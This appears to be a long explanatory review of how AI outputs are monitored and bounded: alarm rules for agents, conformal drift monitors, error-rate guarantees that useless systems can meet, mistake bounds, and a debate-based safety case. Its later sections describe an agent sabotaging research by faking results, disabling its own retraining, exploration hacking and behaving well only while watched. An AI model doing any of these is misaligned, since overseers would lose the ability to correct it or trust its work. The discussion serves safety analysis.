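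Anchors would not have helped in the opening example if the judge had stayed the same while the assistant began making subtler errors. The judge would have scored the old outputs as before but missed more of the new errors. Detecting that change requires trusted labels on current outputs.

### Stopping an agent partway through a task

Some monitors judge an agent while it works, so that a person or program can stop it before it fails. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) turns the scores of any such judge into a rule for raising an alarm. After each action, the method divides the probability of seeing the scores so far in a task that ends in failure by the probability of seeing them in one that ends in success. If both probabilities were exact, this ratio would be the wealth of a gambler betting against success, and Ville's inequality would give the alarm threshold.

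The method has to estimate the probabilities from past tasks, so the bet may not be fair. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore take a separate group of past tasks that succeeded, record the highest ratio each one reached, and choose a threshold that few of them exceeded. If future tasks come from the same source as the past ones, then with high probability the resulting rule flags no more than the permitted share of successful tasks. For a limit of 5%, their version needs at least 116 successful past tasks, and with fewer it never raises an alarm.

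On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several pieces of information, the researchers allowed false alarms on 40% of successful tasks.

| Method | Successful tasks flagged | Failing tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off on the judge's raw score | 60% | 84% |
| Cut-off on the raw score, set from past successes | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

E-valuator was the better of the two methods that stayed within the limit, but it missed 22% of failures. On maths problems, stopping flagged tasks early preserved 86% of the agent's original accuracy and reduced the text it generated to 84% of the original amount.

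The guarantee covers each task separately, so with a 5% limit and a million successful tasks a day, there could be 50,000 false alarms a day. The guarantee also does not limit missed failures, although Sadhuka and colleagues note that a developer could swap the two hypotheses and limit those instead. Either way, past tasks have to be labeled correctly, and future tasks have to resemble them.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* compared E-valuator with a much simpler monitor that raises an alarm when the judge's score first falls below a fixed threshold. The simple monitor was competitive when its threshold was set from labelled examples. On maths problems, it caught somewhat fewer wrong solutions than E-valuator, but earlier, about halfway through the solution.

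The quality of the judge made more difference. All the monitors caught nearly every harmful answer in a dataset for which researchers had specially trained the judge. On conversations in which people deliberately tried to provoke harmful answers, every monitor using a general-purpose judge caught less than 80% of them. The researchers also tried a signal that needs no separate judge, the answering model's own confidence in each word. At a false-alarm limit of about 30%, monitors using this signal caught about half of the wrong maths solutions, while monitors with a separate judge caught more than 90%.

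### Monitoring without labels

Some monitors use no labels and instead look for changes in the data, such as the questions people ask or the model's confidence. Errors can increase without such a change, as when an election makes an old answer wrong although people ask the same question. The data can also change without more errors, as when a flu season changes the questions but doesn't make the answers worse. Deng's argument about two worlds with identical records also applies here, so no monitor that uses only questions and answers can guarantee a bound on errors without further assumptions.

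A common tool is the conformal test martingale. It scores how unusual each new case is and ranks that score among the earlier ones. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, every rank is equally likely. An imaginary gambler bets that new cases will rank as unusual, and large winnings are evidence that the source has changed. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026), which describes software for this, treats the response to an alarm as a separate decision. The change may be harmless or even welcome. For example, the monitor in *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026), which tracks whether a model's stated probabilities match what happens, can raise an alarm because the match has improved.

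Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) try to make such alarms more informative in *WATCH*. Their method adapts to mild changes in the inputs, so these need not cause an alarm. When an alarm does sound, the method identifies whether the correct answers for given inputs have changed or the inputs have become too unfamiliar to adapt to. Detecting a change in the correct answers requires labels, because such a change may not show in the inputs.

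Monitors without labels can also raise alarms when nothing important has changed. In *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), a monitor that counts low-confidence outputs raised an alarm on all 90 streams without drift. The share of these outputs had risen only from 6.1% during calibration to 7.3% on later traffic, but that was enough to trigger the alarms. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) found that one popular measure of drift raised alarms almost constantly on batches of fewer than about 200 cases.

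Conformal monitors have a formal limit on false alarms only if the data are exchangeable. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, tested this guarantee on forecasts of electricity use, traffic, weather and transformer data. An add-on program adjusted each forecasting model as the true values arrived, and a conformal monitor tracked the forecast errors, so this monitor used labels. Its nominal false-alarm limit was 5%, but it raised an alarm in all 135 runs in which the researchers had not corrupted the data. The textbook version of the test raised an alarm in all 180 runs, when the guarantee would allow about nine.

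One cause was that the forecasts overlapped. Each covered the next 96 time steps, so two consecutive forecasts shared 95 of their 96 true values. One unusual value could therefore raise 96 scores in a row, letting the gambler win repeatedly on a single event. The researchers confirmed this with simulated data from an unchanging source. The textbook test raised an alarm in two or three of 60 runs when the forecasts shared no values, and in 58 or 59 when they overlapped. Using only every 96th score restored the guarantee in the simulation when the scoring rule was fixed and correct. On the real data, it greatly reduced the alarms but did not restore a guarantee.

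The alarms also caused damage, because each one triggered a partial reset of the add-on program. With the reset, forecast errors grew out of control in 60 of 450 runs, which included runs with corrupted data. Without the reset, this happened once. The add-on program could also hide real changes by adapting to them. After a lasting shift, a change detector raised an alarm in 28 of 45 runs when it monitored the original model's errors, and in none when it monitored the adjusted model's errors.

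Tuning a monitor to avoid false alarms on real data can make it miss most problems. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) set alarm thresholds on shuffled data, then ran the monitors on two real streams in their original order. False-alarm rates were 68% to 99%. Setting the thresholds on data in the original order removed the false alarms, but the monitors then detected almost none of the problems they were designed to detect. The betting monitor with a fixed error limit avoids this trade-off because it does not assume exchangeability, but it needs correct labels.

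### When trusted labels are late, disputed or wrong

Trusted labels often arrive late. For example, a 96-step forecast can't have a complete label until 96 steps later. Han and colleagues found that adjusting the forecasts helped in 12 of 15 combinations of model and dataset when the program received each label immediately, which is impossible in practice. With realistic delays, the adjustments made the forecasts worse in all 15.

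Experts also disagree. *EuroExec* (2026), which used human experts to evaluate language models on business decisions, acknowledges that another group of experts would have produced different numbers. It adds that comparing newer models becomes harder over time, as the organisation loses access to the original experts. An evaluation with no end date will outlast its first panel, and the new panel's different judgments can be mistaken for a change in the assistant.

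Some sets of trusted labels come partly from a model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of the 54 items in a test of code quality, and a model calibrated on those scores labelled the other 39. Comparing a judge model with such labels mostly measures its agreement with another model.

Even small mistakes in trusted labels limit what an evaluation can establish. If experts wrongly reject 0.5% of good answers, no number of their labels can show that even a perfect assistant meets an error limit of 0.1%, unless someone can measure and correct the experts' mistakes.

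The problem is worse when the system is more accurate than the people checking it. Suppose experts are wrong about 3% of hard questions. An assistant that always gives the experts' answer would appear to make no errors, while one that is always right would appear to err 3% of the time. If an assistant improved from the first to the second, a monitor with a 1% limit would eventually raise an alarm. Dorner and colleagues prove that a judge that marks answers against its own can completely reverse the ranking of systems better than itself, if those systems are right wherever the judge is right. To illustrate this, they used GPT-4's answers to mark Claude's exam answers, along with copies in which they had corrected some of Claude's mistakes. The score fell as they corrected more answers.

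People can still judge a more capable system if checking an answer is much easier than finding it. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof line by line, whoever wrote it. A doctor who reads the assistant's advice on a rare disease has no equivalent check, and may not find out for years, or ever, whether the advice was right.

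## Can a system meet a guaranteed error rate without being any good?

Yes, even a system with no useful information can meet a guaranteed error rate. Some methods hold the long-run error rate at a chosen target on every possible stream of data, including one designed by an adversary. As well as measuring errors, these methods push the error rate to the target by making the system's answers vaguer or more specific. Similarly, a weather forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass many reasonable tests by randomising the forecasts.

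### An error rate that corrects itself

Suppose a doctor describes a patient, and the assistant returns a list of possible diagnoses. The doctor later learns the right diagnosis, and the list counts as an error, or a miss, if it left that diagnosis out. Statisticians call such a list a prediction set, and they call the share of sets that contain the right answer the coverage. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced a simple way to hold coverage at a target such as 90%.

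The method scores how badly each candidate fits the model's prediction. It keeps the candidates whose scores are no higher than the (1 − α_t) quantile of past scores, where α_t is a working error level. A lower level gives a longer list. After each label, the level changes to

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − X_t).

Here α is the target error rate, X_t is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and γ is the step size. With a target of 10% and the paper's step size of 0.005, each miss lowers the level by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005.

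If the level falls below 0, the list includes every possible diagnosis. It cannot miss, so the level rises at the next step. If the level goes above 1, the list is empty and must miss, so the level falls. The level therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up all the changes over T outputs gives

α_{T+1} = α_1 + γ(αT − number of misses),

and since α_{T+1} cannot leave its range,

|misses/T − α| ≤ (max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ)/(γT).

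If the level starts at 0.1, the number of misses is never more than 181 below or 21 above a tenth of the number of lists. The upper limit is tighter because the level starts close to 0 and cannot fall much further. After a million lists, there are between 99,819 and 100,021 misses, but after only 1,000, there could be anywhere from none to about 120. The proof uses no probability, so it holds however the patients, the model or medicine change, as long as the labels are correct. The lower limit means that even a model that always ranked the right diagnosis first would end up missing 10% of the time, because its successes would keep raising the level until some lists were empty.

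Gibbs and Candès tested the method on predictions of how much share prices would fluctuate. They showed results for four of 12 stocks, chosen because a version with a fixed level clearly failed on them. The fixed version's coverage over two-year windows was sometimes far from 90%, as with the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The adaptive version's coverage varied no more than it would if errors occurred independently at a rate of 10%.

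*Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings* (Feldman, Ringel and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to other bounded losses, such as the share of pixels that an image model gets wrong. The paper tested it on a model that estimates distances in images of a road. The model gave a range for each pixel, and the ranges had to contain the true distance 80% of the time. They did so 80.00% of the time but were 18 metres wide on average, and the guarantee doesn't limit their width.

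### Ten percent errors with no knowledge

Feldman and colleagues' theorem requires only that the system can give two extreme answers, one that includes every possibility and has a loss below the target, and one that includes none and has a loss above it. Even a model that scored diagnoses at random would meet the same bound.

A system can meet the target error rate without a model. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that ignores the data and outputs the full set 90% of the time and the empty set 10% of the time. For the doctor, this would mean nine lists of every known disease followed by one blank page. If this useless system repeats that pattern, its number of misses is always within one of the target, which is a better guarantee than the adaptive method's 181.

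The useless system also meets some of the stronger guarantees. Any ten consecutive lists contain exactly one miss, so its error rate is on target in every recent period as well as over its lifetime. The rate can also be on target in every group if the system repeats the pattern separately for men and women, or for each hospital.

Researchers accept such a weak guarantee because stronger ones need assumptions about the data. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that long-run coverage is generally the best one can hope for when the data may be arbitrary. A guarantee for each prediction would essentially force the system to include every possible answer every time.

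### Ruling out empty answers

The most direct remedy is to measure the size of the sets. For this reason, *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) tracks average set size alongside coverage in its study of systems that must choose at each step between giving a set and asking for the right answer.

But no method can guarantee both the target coverage and short intervals on every stream. Srinivas (2025), in *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees*, gives an example in which the system has to cover half of the numbers in a series. In the first half of the series, the numbers lie between 0 and 0.001. In the second half, they either spread out between 0 and 1 or shrink to between 0 and 0.000001. The system should cover the early numbers if the later ones will spread out, and wait for the later ones if they will shrink. It cannot know which will happen, so in one of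 the two cases its intervals will be at least about 125 times longer on average than the best fixed interval. Srinivas proves that a system can keep its intervals reasonably short on every stream only by missing several times more often than the target allows.

Bhatnagar and colleagues use regret, which is the system's total loss minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. For a target of 10%, the loss is 0.9 for each unit by which a range is too narrow and 0.1 for each unit by which it is too wide. Suppose ranges can extend up to 10 units either side of a prediction, and the right answer is always 5 units away. The useless system loses 0.5 on each full range and 4.5 on each empty one, or 0.9 on average. A fixed range of 5 units either side loses nothing, so the useless system's regret grows in proportion to the number of predictions. Bhatnagar and colleagues' method keeps regret low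 over every stretch of time.

Low regret cannot replace a bound on coverage. Ramalingam, Kiyani and Roth (2025), in *The Relationship between No-Regret Learning and Online Conformal Prediction*, show that low regret implies the right coverage for i.i.d. data but not for data chosen by an adversary. They find a closer link between a stricter form of regret and a stricter form of coverage, which requires the right error rate within each group of predictions that use similar thresholds. The useless system fails this stricter test because its full sets never miss and its empty sets always do.

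*Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction* (Liang, Ren and Chen, 2026) adds up the gap between the actual and target chance of coverage at each prediction. For the useless system, the gap is 10 percentage points on nine predictions and 90 on the tenth, or 18 on average. The paper's method recalibrates when it detects drift, which brings the average gap towards zero if the data are independent and change abruptly only a limited number of times. Yet a system could have no gap without using any information about the patient, by giving everyone the same list of common diagnoses, chosen to cover 90% of cases.

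Holding the error rate very close to the target can also make a good system worse. A system with an independent 10% chance of a miss on each output makes about 100,000 misses in a million outputs, give or take 300. The adaptive method allows a deviation of only 181, so even this ideal system would eventually break the bound. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) shows when this matters. If the permitted deviation in the rate shrinks no faster than 1/√T, a method can enforce the bound on every stream and still do about as well on i.i.d. data as one without the constraint. If it shrinks faster, the constraint makes the total number of departures from the ideal predictions grow faster over a long run than it otherwise would. The paper's method gives a full or empty set only when the next outcome could otherwise break the bound. In simulations of 250,000 steps with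 a loose bound, it hardly ever needed to.

### A low error rate from rarely answering

A system can also keep its error rate low by withholding answers, as a gate does when it blocks nearly everything. Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, measured how often this happens with a method for AI agents that look up documents, call software tools and then answer. A wrong document or a bad tool output can spoil an answer that looks fine, so the method gives each step a risk score S_j between 0 and 1 and combines the scores into one for the whole run:

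S = 1 − (1 − S_1)(1 − S_2) … (1 − S_n).

The method accepts a run if S is at most a threshold λ. Otherwise it intervenes, for example by abstaining, searching again or passing the case to a person. The loss is 1 if the method accepts a run in which any step failed, and 0 if the run succeeded or the method intervened. The method sets λ as high as it can while keeping the average loss on past runs, with a small correction, below a target. This limits the expected loss on the next run if past and future runs are exchangeable. Unlike adaptive conformal inference, the method therefore has no guarantee on arbitrary streams.

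In one test, Opoku and Banahene set a target of 8% and simulated a shift to worse searches and less reliable tools. After the shift, the loss was only 0.3%, but the method intervened in 97.7% of runs. Interventions count as zero loss, so a rule that accepted nothing would have had a loss of zero. The 0.3% is the share of all runs that were accepted and failed. Since the method accepted only 2.3% of runs, about 13% of the runs it accepted failed.

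Another test used a working agent that searched public text and called a simple counting tool. After the shift, searches failed in 91% of runs, so it was reasonable for the method to intervene often, and it did so in 86.4% of runs. Its loss was 5.5%, well within the 8% target, but about 40% of the accepted runs had failed at some step. Someone who received an answer and knew only the target would have trusted that answer far too much.

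The method's low loss comes partly from choosing better runs to accept, not only from withholding. In a question-answering test, it intervened in 58.1% of runs and had a loss of 1.0%. A rule that scored only the final answer intervened about as often, in 58.8% of runs, but had a loss of 12.2%. Opoku and Banahene recommend always reporting the intervention rate with the loss, because a method can look safe by refusing almost everything.

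### Passing a forecasting test without knowledge

Suppose a forecaster announces the probability of rain each day. A common test is calibration, which means that it should rain on about 70% of the days when the forecast is about 70%. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities will eventually pass. But if it rains exactly every other day, a forecaster who always says 50% will also pass, without noticing the pattern.

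That forecaster knew how often it rains, but Foster and Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can be calibrated without knowing this. *A nonmanipulable test* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2009) explains that a forecaster who picks forecasts with a suitable random device will eventually be calibrated on every possible sequence of wet and dry days. The randomness is essential because an enemy who controlled the weather could defeat any fixed forecasting rule by making it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keeping it dry otherwise. If the forecast is random, the enemy has to choose the weather without knowing the forecast.

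Sandroni in 2003, and Olszewski and Sandroni in 2008, extended the result from calibration to a broad class of tests. It applies under three conditions:

- The test very probably passes a forecaster who announces the true probabilities, whatever they are.
- The verdict depends only on the forecasts actually made and the weather that followed.
- The forecaster knows the test in advance and may randomise.

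The proof treats the test as a game between the forecaster and nature. Nature chooses a process μ that generates the weather. The forecaster chooses a theory, meaning a complete rule for making forecasts, and may draw it at random from a distribution ζ. Let F(ζ, μ) be the probability that the forecaster passes. If the forecaster could see μ first, announcing it would pass with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the test's chance of failing a true theory. The minimax theorem, a basic result of game theory, states that when both sides can randomise, the order of moves makes no difference:

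sup_ζ min_μ F(ζ, μ) = min_μ sup_ζ F(ζ, μ) ≥ 1 − ε.

The left side is what the forecaster can achieve by moving first, without knowing μ. Some random strategy must therefore pass with probability arbitrarily close to 1 − ε, whatever nature does. *A prequential test for exchangeable theories* (2013) gives this argument for tests that reach a verdict after a finite number of days.

Penalties do not solve the problem. Suppose a client pays a forecaster $1 and charges a $10 fine for failing the test. An ignorant forecaster who can pass 99% of the time still earns 90 cents on average. A fine large enough to deter this forecaster could also deter an informed one, who may fail just as often.

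### Tests that ignorance would fail

Olszewski and Sandroni (2009) constructed a test that the true theory passes with probability 1 but that no random strategy can pass on every sequence. The test uses the forecaster's whole theory, including forecasts for weather that never occurred. Every random strategy is certain to fail on a topologically large set of sequences, but such a set can have probability zero. For any finite list of processes, an ignorant forecaster can still choose a strategy that passes with high probability if one of them generates the weather. An evaluator who sees only an AI system's actual outputs cannot run this kind of test, but one with a fixed copy of the system could check how it would have answered in other circumstances.

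Comparing forecasters is more practical. *Comparative Testing of Experts* (Al-Najjar and Weinstein, 2008) showed that if one of two forecasters knows the true probabilities, a simple test can identify which. The test compares how much probability each forecaster gave to the events that occurred. An uninformed forecaster can do as well as the informed one only by making nearly the same forecasts. If neither is informed, though, the one who does better may still know very little.

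Another limit is computational, because the minimax argument proves that a winning strategy exists but not that anyone can find it. In *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, Fortnow and Vohra (2009) constructed a test that runs quickly but that an ignorant forecaster could fool only by solving computationally hard problems. The test protects the tester only as long as those problems are too hard for the system being tested.

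An evaluator of the assistant can use a simpler method, which is to score usefulness and errors together. With a 1% limit on errors, a right answer could earn 1 point, a withheld answer 0 and a wrong answer −99. If the assistant answers a share s of questions and gets a share e of those wrong, its average score is

s(1 − 100e).

An assistant that withholds every answer scores zero, and an assistant can score above zero only if it errs on less than 1% of the questions it answers. For an 8% limit, the matching penalty is 11.5 points. With that penalty, the agent in Opoku and Banahene's second test would have scored about −0.55 per run, which is worse than if it had accepted nothing, even though its loss was within the target.

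A system can still get a positive score just because the cases are easy. With a 1% limit, a model that approves every payment would score 0.9 if one payment in 1,000 were fraudulent. The evaluator therefore has to compare the system with the best simple strategy on the same cases. The imaginary gambler from the earlier sections can make this comparison by betting that the system will outscore that strategy. By Ville's inequality, large winnings would be strong evidence of a real advantage, however long the evaluation ran. The gambler would win nothing by betting on a model that approves every payment, because its score would always equal the simple strategy's.

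## Can learning from corrections keep the total number of errors finite?

Learning from corrections keeps the total number of errors below a fixed limit, however long the system runs, if the system starts with a suitable set of candidate rules, including one that is always right, and someone keeps correcting a share of the system's mistakes. If every candidate is flawed, learning can bring the error rate close to that of the best one, but the total usually keeps growing. Learning from mistakes also fails when a single mistake can't be repaired or stops the corrections.

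### Ten mistakes in an endless run

Suppose the assistant has to say whether each of ten drugs is safe to take with alcohol. Each drug is either safe or unsafe, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible rules, and one of them is right. Users ask about the drugs in any order, forever, and a pharmacist reveals the truth after each answer.

The halving algorithm answers each question with the majority vote of the rules that have never been wrong. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half the remaining rules drop out. The right rule never drops out, so after ten mistakes it is the only one left and an eleventh is impossible.

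With N candidates, the limit is log₂ N mistakes, as *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) explains. A billion candidates would raise it only to 29. The proof uses no probability, so the limit holds even if users choose their questions to cause mistakes. But the limit does not restrict when the mistakes happen. If nobody asks about the tenth drug for 50 years, the assistant may make its tenth mistake after that.

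The pharmacist doesn't have to check every answer. Suppose the assistant learns only from a random audit of one answer in a thousand. At most ten of the audited answers can be wrong, and each mistake has a one in a thousand chance of being audited, so the expected number of mistakes is at most 10,000. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this result in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*. The expected total stays finite even if the assistant runs forever, but the audits have to continue forever too.

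The limit also depends on the correct rule staying the same. Suppose a manufacturer sometimes changes a drug, so that a different rule becomes correct. The assistant can start again with all 1,024 rules whenever none is left. This happens only if the correct rule has changed since the last start, and the assistant makes at most 11 mistakes between one start and the next. With one change a year, it makes at most about 11 mistakes a year in the long run, but the total no longer has a limit.

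### The Littlestone dimension

An assistant can sometimes learn the right rule with very few errors even when there are many candidates. If exactly one of 1,024 drugs is unsafe, there are again 1,024 possible rules. But an assistant that calls every drug safe until it is corrected will make at most one error, because that correction identifies the unsafe drug.

In the 1980s the computer scientist Nick Littlestone found a more accurate measure. It is based on an opponent who asks yes-or-no questions and declares each of the assistant's answers wrong, but only while at least one candidate rule fits everything declared so far. The opponent's plan is a tree, with the first question at the top and two branches below each question, one for each possible answer. The Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest tree in which every path fits some candidate. This dimension is 10 for the ten drugs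 and 1 for the single unsafe drug.

*Optimal Prediction Using Expert Advice and Randomized Littlestone Dimension* (Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) explains that this dimension, d, is the lowest limit on mistakes that a system can guarantee without randomising. The opponent can force d mistakes by working down the tree. To make no more than d, the assistant groups the remaining candidates by their answer to the current question and gives the answer of the group with the larger dimension. The two groups cannot both have dimension d, because joining their trees under the current question would produce a tree of depth d + 1. Each mistake therefore lowers the remaining candidates' dimension by at least 1. Randomising the answers can at best halve the expected number of mistakes.

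### A finite total that nobody can state in advance

Even very simple rules can have an infinite Littlestone dimension. Suppose a drug is safe up to some unknown dose between 0 and 1 gram. The opponent asks whether half a gram is safe and declares the answer wrong. It then does the same with the midpoint of the remaining range, and continues forever. If the highest safe dose could take only 1,024 values, the assistant would again make at most ten mistakes.

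This opponent never has to settle on a true dose. In *When Is Inductive Inference Possible?*, Lu (2023) studies an easier problem, where the truth is fixed from the start and the limit on mistakes may depend on what that truth is. Lu proves that such a limit exists exactly when the candidates can be grouped into a finite or infinite list of sets, each with a finite Littlestone dimension.

For example, if the highest safe dose in grams is a fraction, the assistant can put all the fractions in a list and always use the first one that fits every answer so far. If the correct fraction is the thousandth on the list, the assistant makes at most 999 mistakes. No such list exists if the dose may be any real number. Computer programs can also be listed, so with unlimited computing power a system could eventually stop making mistakes about any sequence that a program generates.

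A developer could not use this result to promise at most 500 wrong answers, though, because the limit depends on where the truth is in the list, which nobody knows in advance.

Errors are easier to limit when questions are random than when an opponent chooses them. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) shows that with a finite set of candidates and i.i.d. questions, the chance of error falls exponentially, so the expected total is finite. For a threshold such as the highest safe dose, no method can guarantee a decline faster than 1/n after n examples, and that rate does not guarantee a finite total because the sum of 1/n is infinite.

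This infinite total can grow so slowly that it stays small in practice. If users ask about doses spread evenly between 0 and 1 gram, and the assistant places its threshold in the middle of the uncertain range, its chance of error on question n is about 1/(2n). At a million questions a day, it would make about seven mistakes on the first day and about 12 in total over the first century.

### When every rule is flawed

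The candidate rules for a real assistant are unlikely to include a perfect one, because the questions are messy and the right answers change. In that case, researchers measure the system's regret, which here means how many more errors it makes than the best candidate.

Suppose there are only two candidates, one that always answers yes and one that always answers no, and a fair coin flip decides each right answer. Any system will be wrong about half the time. But after T flips, one side of the coin will usually be ahead, and the candidate that always gave that answer will have made about 0.4√T fewer errors than the system on average. This gap, the regret, is about 400 errors after a million flips and 4,000 after 100 million. The regret falls from 0.04% to 0.004% of all answers, but its total keeps growing.

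Lu points out that regret of this order is unavoidable whenever there are at least two candidates. *Model Theory and Machine Learning* (2018) cites a lower bound of √(dT/8) for candidates with Littlestone dimension d. Known algorithms come close to this bound, so the system's error rate still approaches that of the best candidate if the Littlestone dimension is finite.

Filmus and colleagues show that regret depends on how often the best candidate is wrong, not on how long the system runs. If the best candidate makes k errors in total, the lowest achievable number of errors is

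k + Θ(√(kd) + d),

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". If the best candidate makes 100 errors in its whole life and d is 10, the regret is roughly 40 times some constant, even in an endless run.

If the best candidate is wrong 1% of the time, however, k grows by 10,000 a day for the assistant. After a year, k would be 3.65 million, while √(kd) would be only about 6,000. Nearly all the errors would come from the candidates' own limitations, so more corrections would not help much and the developer would need better candidates.

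### When single errors matter little

In 2021 the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a setting in which a bound on average behaviour would be enough. He called a situation low-stakes if a small number of decisions can't do much damage. The system may then do badly for a while when its inputs change, but retraining on fresh data corrects it before the losses become serious. The developer doesn't have to anticipate difficult cases, because the system can learn from them as they arise.

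Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, give the formal condition. Let ρ be the most value that a single decision can gain or lose, and let k now be the number of decisions before the system learns from the latest data. With a perfect training objective, the system's total loss compared with an aligned system, one that does what its developers intend, would be at most a constant times

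ρk√T

after T decisions. The situation is low-stakes if ρk, the damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

How often the developer retrains the system greatly affects this bound. No system can lose more than ρT in T decisions, and ρk√T is smaller than that only when T is greater than k². If the constant is 1 and the developer retrains the assistant every night, k is a million, and the bound is uninformative until the assistant has given a trillion answers, which takes about 2,700 years. With retraining after every thousand answers, the bound becomes informative after a day. The actual loss may be much smaller than the bound. But standard proofs of such bounds require a convex loss function, shaped like a bowl with no separate dips, and neural networks do not have one, so the bound is plausible for them but these proofs don't establish it.

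A more serious objection is that one error may disable the correction process. An agent that can reach its own training system might switch off the retraining or feed it false data, and nobody would then correct its later errors. If one decision can do this, ρ is enormous and the situation is not low-stakes. The definition of low stakes only assumes that this cannot happen, so a developer has to show separately that the agent cannot interfere with its training. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that such evidence may be necessary.

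### A safety case that relies on continued training

Buhl and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, apply the low-stakes idea to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. They sketch a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe for a particular use. The main danger they consider is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

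The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers send it a question, and it works for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, in which it might do as much work as a human does in one or two weeks. It then returns something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre.

The developers train the agent through debate. Two AI systems argue over whether an answer is right, a model that imitates human judges decides who won, and the training rewards the winner. The developers hope that honesty is the best strategy, because the opponent will expose a false claim. After deployment, debate continues on every action the agent takes, and the developers regularly retrain the agent on the results.

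The safety case makes four claims:

- Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
- An agent that plays well gives wrong answers at most a small share ε′ of the time.
- Continued training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit ε during deployment.
- The agent cannot cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

The fourth claim assumes that sabotage takes many bad actions. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in each run and ε is 0.1%, so it makes about ten errors per run. If a convincing fake paper would take 100 bad actions, ten are not enough. Buhl and colleagues cautiously assume that the agent uses its errors as harmfully as possible.

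This calculation requires the limit to hold within each run, since the average over many runs could be low even if one run was very bad. The runs also have to be isolated from each other, or the agent could spread its sabotage over several of them. Continued training may also make the agent more capable, so it might later need fewer than 100 bad actions.

The safety case does not promise a finite total of errors. In the version of the bound that allows for imperfect training, the total loss grows like

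ρk√T + ρε′T.

The second term grows in proportion to time, so the agent can keep making errors at a constant rate forever. Buhl and colleagues argue only that these errors would be harmless in this setting.

The argument fails when a few errors can do great harm. The fourth claim is then false by definition, and the third fails because retraining would come too late. An agent that behaved well only while it expected correction could do that harm before anyone retrained it.

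Buhl and colleagues say that the argument is not strong with current techniques, even for low stakes. One major gap is exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids certain strategies so that training will not reinforce them. The model could then appear to have fully learned the debate game when it had not, and nobody yet has a reliable way to rule this out. The argument also requires the human judgements behind the rewards to be free of serious systematic errors.

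### Asking for help when errors are irreparable

Trial and error cannot teach an agent to avoid a mistake that it can make only once. Plaut and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent choosing between two untried actions, one of which leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. If the agent knows nothing about either action, it can only guess.

Such an agent could instead learn from a mentor, such as a doctor who supervises an AI doctor. In the 2024 model by Plaut and colleagues, the agent at each step either acts or asks the mentor what to do. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of never causing a catastrophe minus the agent's own chance. Both chances are calculated by the chain rule as before.

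The agent also needs a way to apply the mentor's advice to new situations. The model assumes local generalization, meaning that an action the mentor takes in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. If the two situations are a distance D apart, using the mentor's action from the first in the second adds at most L × D to the chance of catastrophe, where L is a fixed number. For example, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer.

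This assumption alone is not enough. The 2024 paper proves that if the share of steps at which an agent asks for help falls to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1 as the run gets longer. In the worst case, then, an agent on a long run is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

The proof divides situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so that advice about one section doesn't help the agent in the others. For example, suppose L = 1 and situations are spread evenly along a line of length 1, divided into 10,000 sections. The wrong action is most dangerous in the middle of a section, where it causes a catastrophe one time in 20,000. An agent that asks for help 1,000 times in a million steps must guess in at least 9,000 sections. Its chance of avoiding a catastrophe over the million steps is at most about one in 77,000.

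The agent can do much better if it knows that the mentor's policy belongs to a set with finite Littlestone dimension. In the 2025 version of the method, the agent asks for help at a randomly chosen share q of steps and uses the answers to learn the mentor's policy. It also asks whenever the current situation is unfamiliar, meaning more than a distance ε from every recorded situation in which the mentor took the action the agent is considering.

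The random questions limit how often the agent departs from the mentor's policy. As with the audited drug answers, the expected number of departures is at most d/q. The questions about unfamiliar situations limit the harm from each departure, since a similar case is always on record. Each departure adds at most Lε to the risk, so the total added risk is at most

Lεd/q.

With d = 10, q = 1/1,000, L = 1 and ε equal to one millionth, this is 1%.

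The drawback is that the agent may face many unfamiliar situations. If one number between 0 and 1 describes each situation, the agent may need on the order of a million answers before every new situation is within a millionth of a recorded one. With two such numbers, it may need on the order of a trillion.

### A long run and an endless one

The main theorems of both papers require the developer to know the length of the run, T, in advance. For a longer run, the developer chooses a smaller q and a smaller ε. As T grows, both the total added risk and the share of steps with a question go to zero. In the 2025 paper, the limit on the added risk shrinks roughly like

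T^(−1/(2n+2)),

where n is the number of features that describe a situation. This is very slow. If all the constants equal 1, the limit reaches 1% for a run of 10^12 steps with two features, but only for a run of 10^44 steps with ten.

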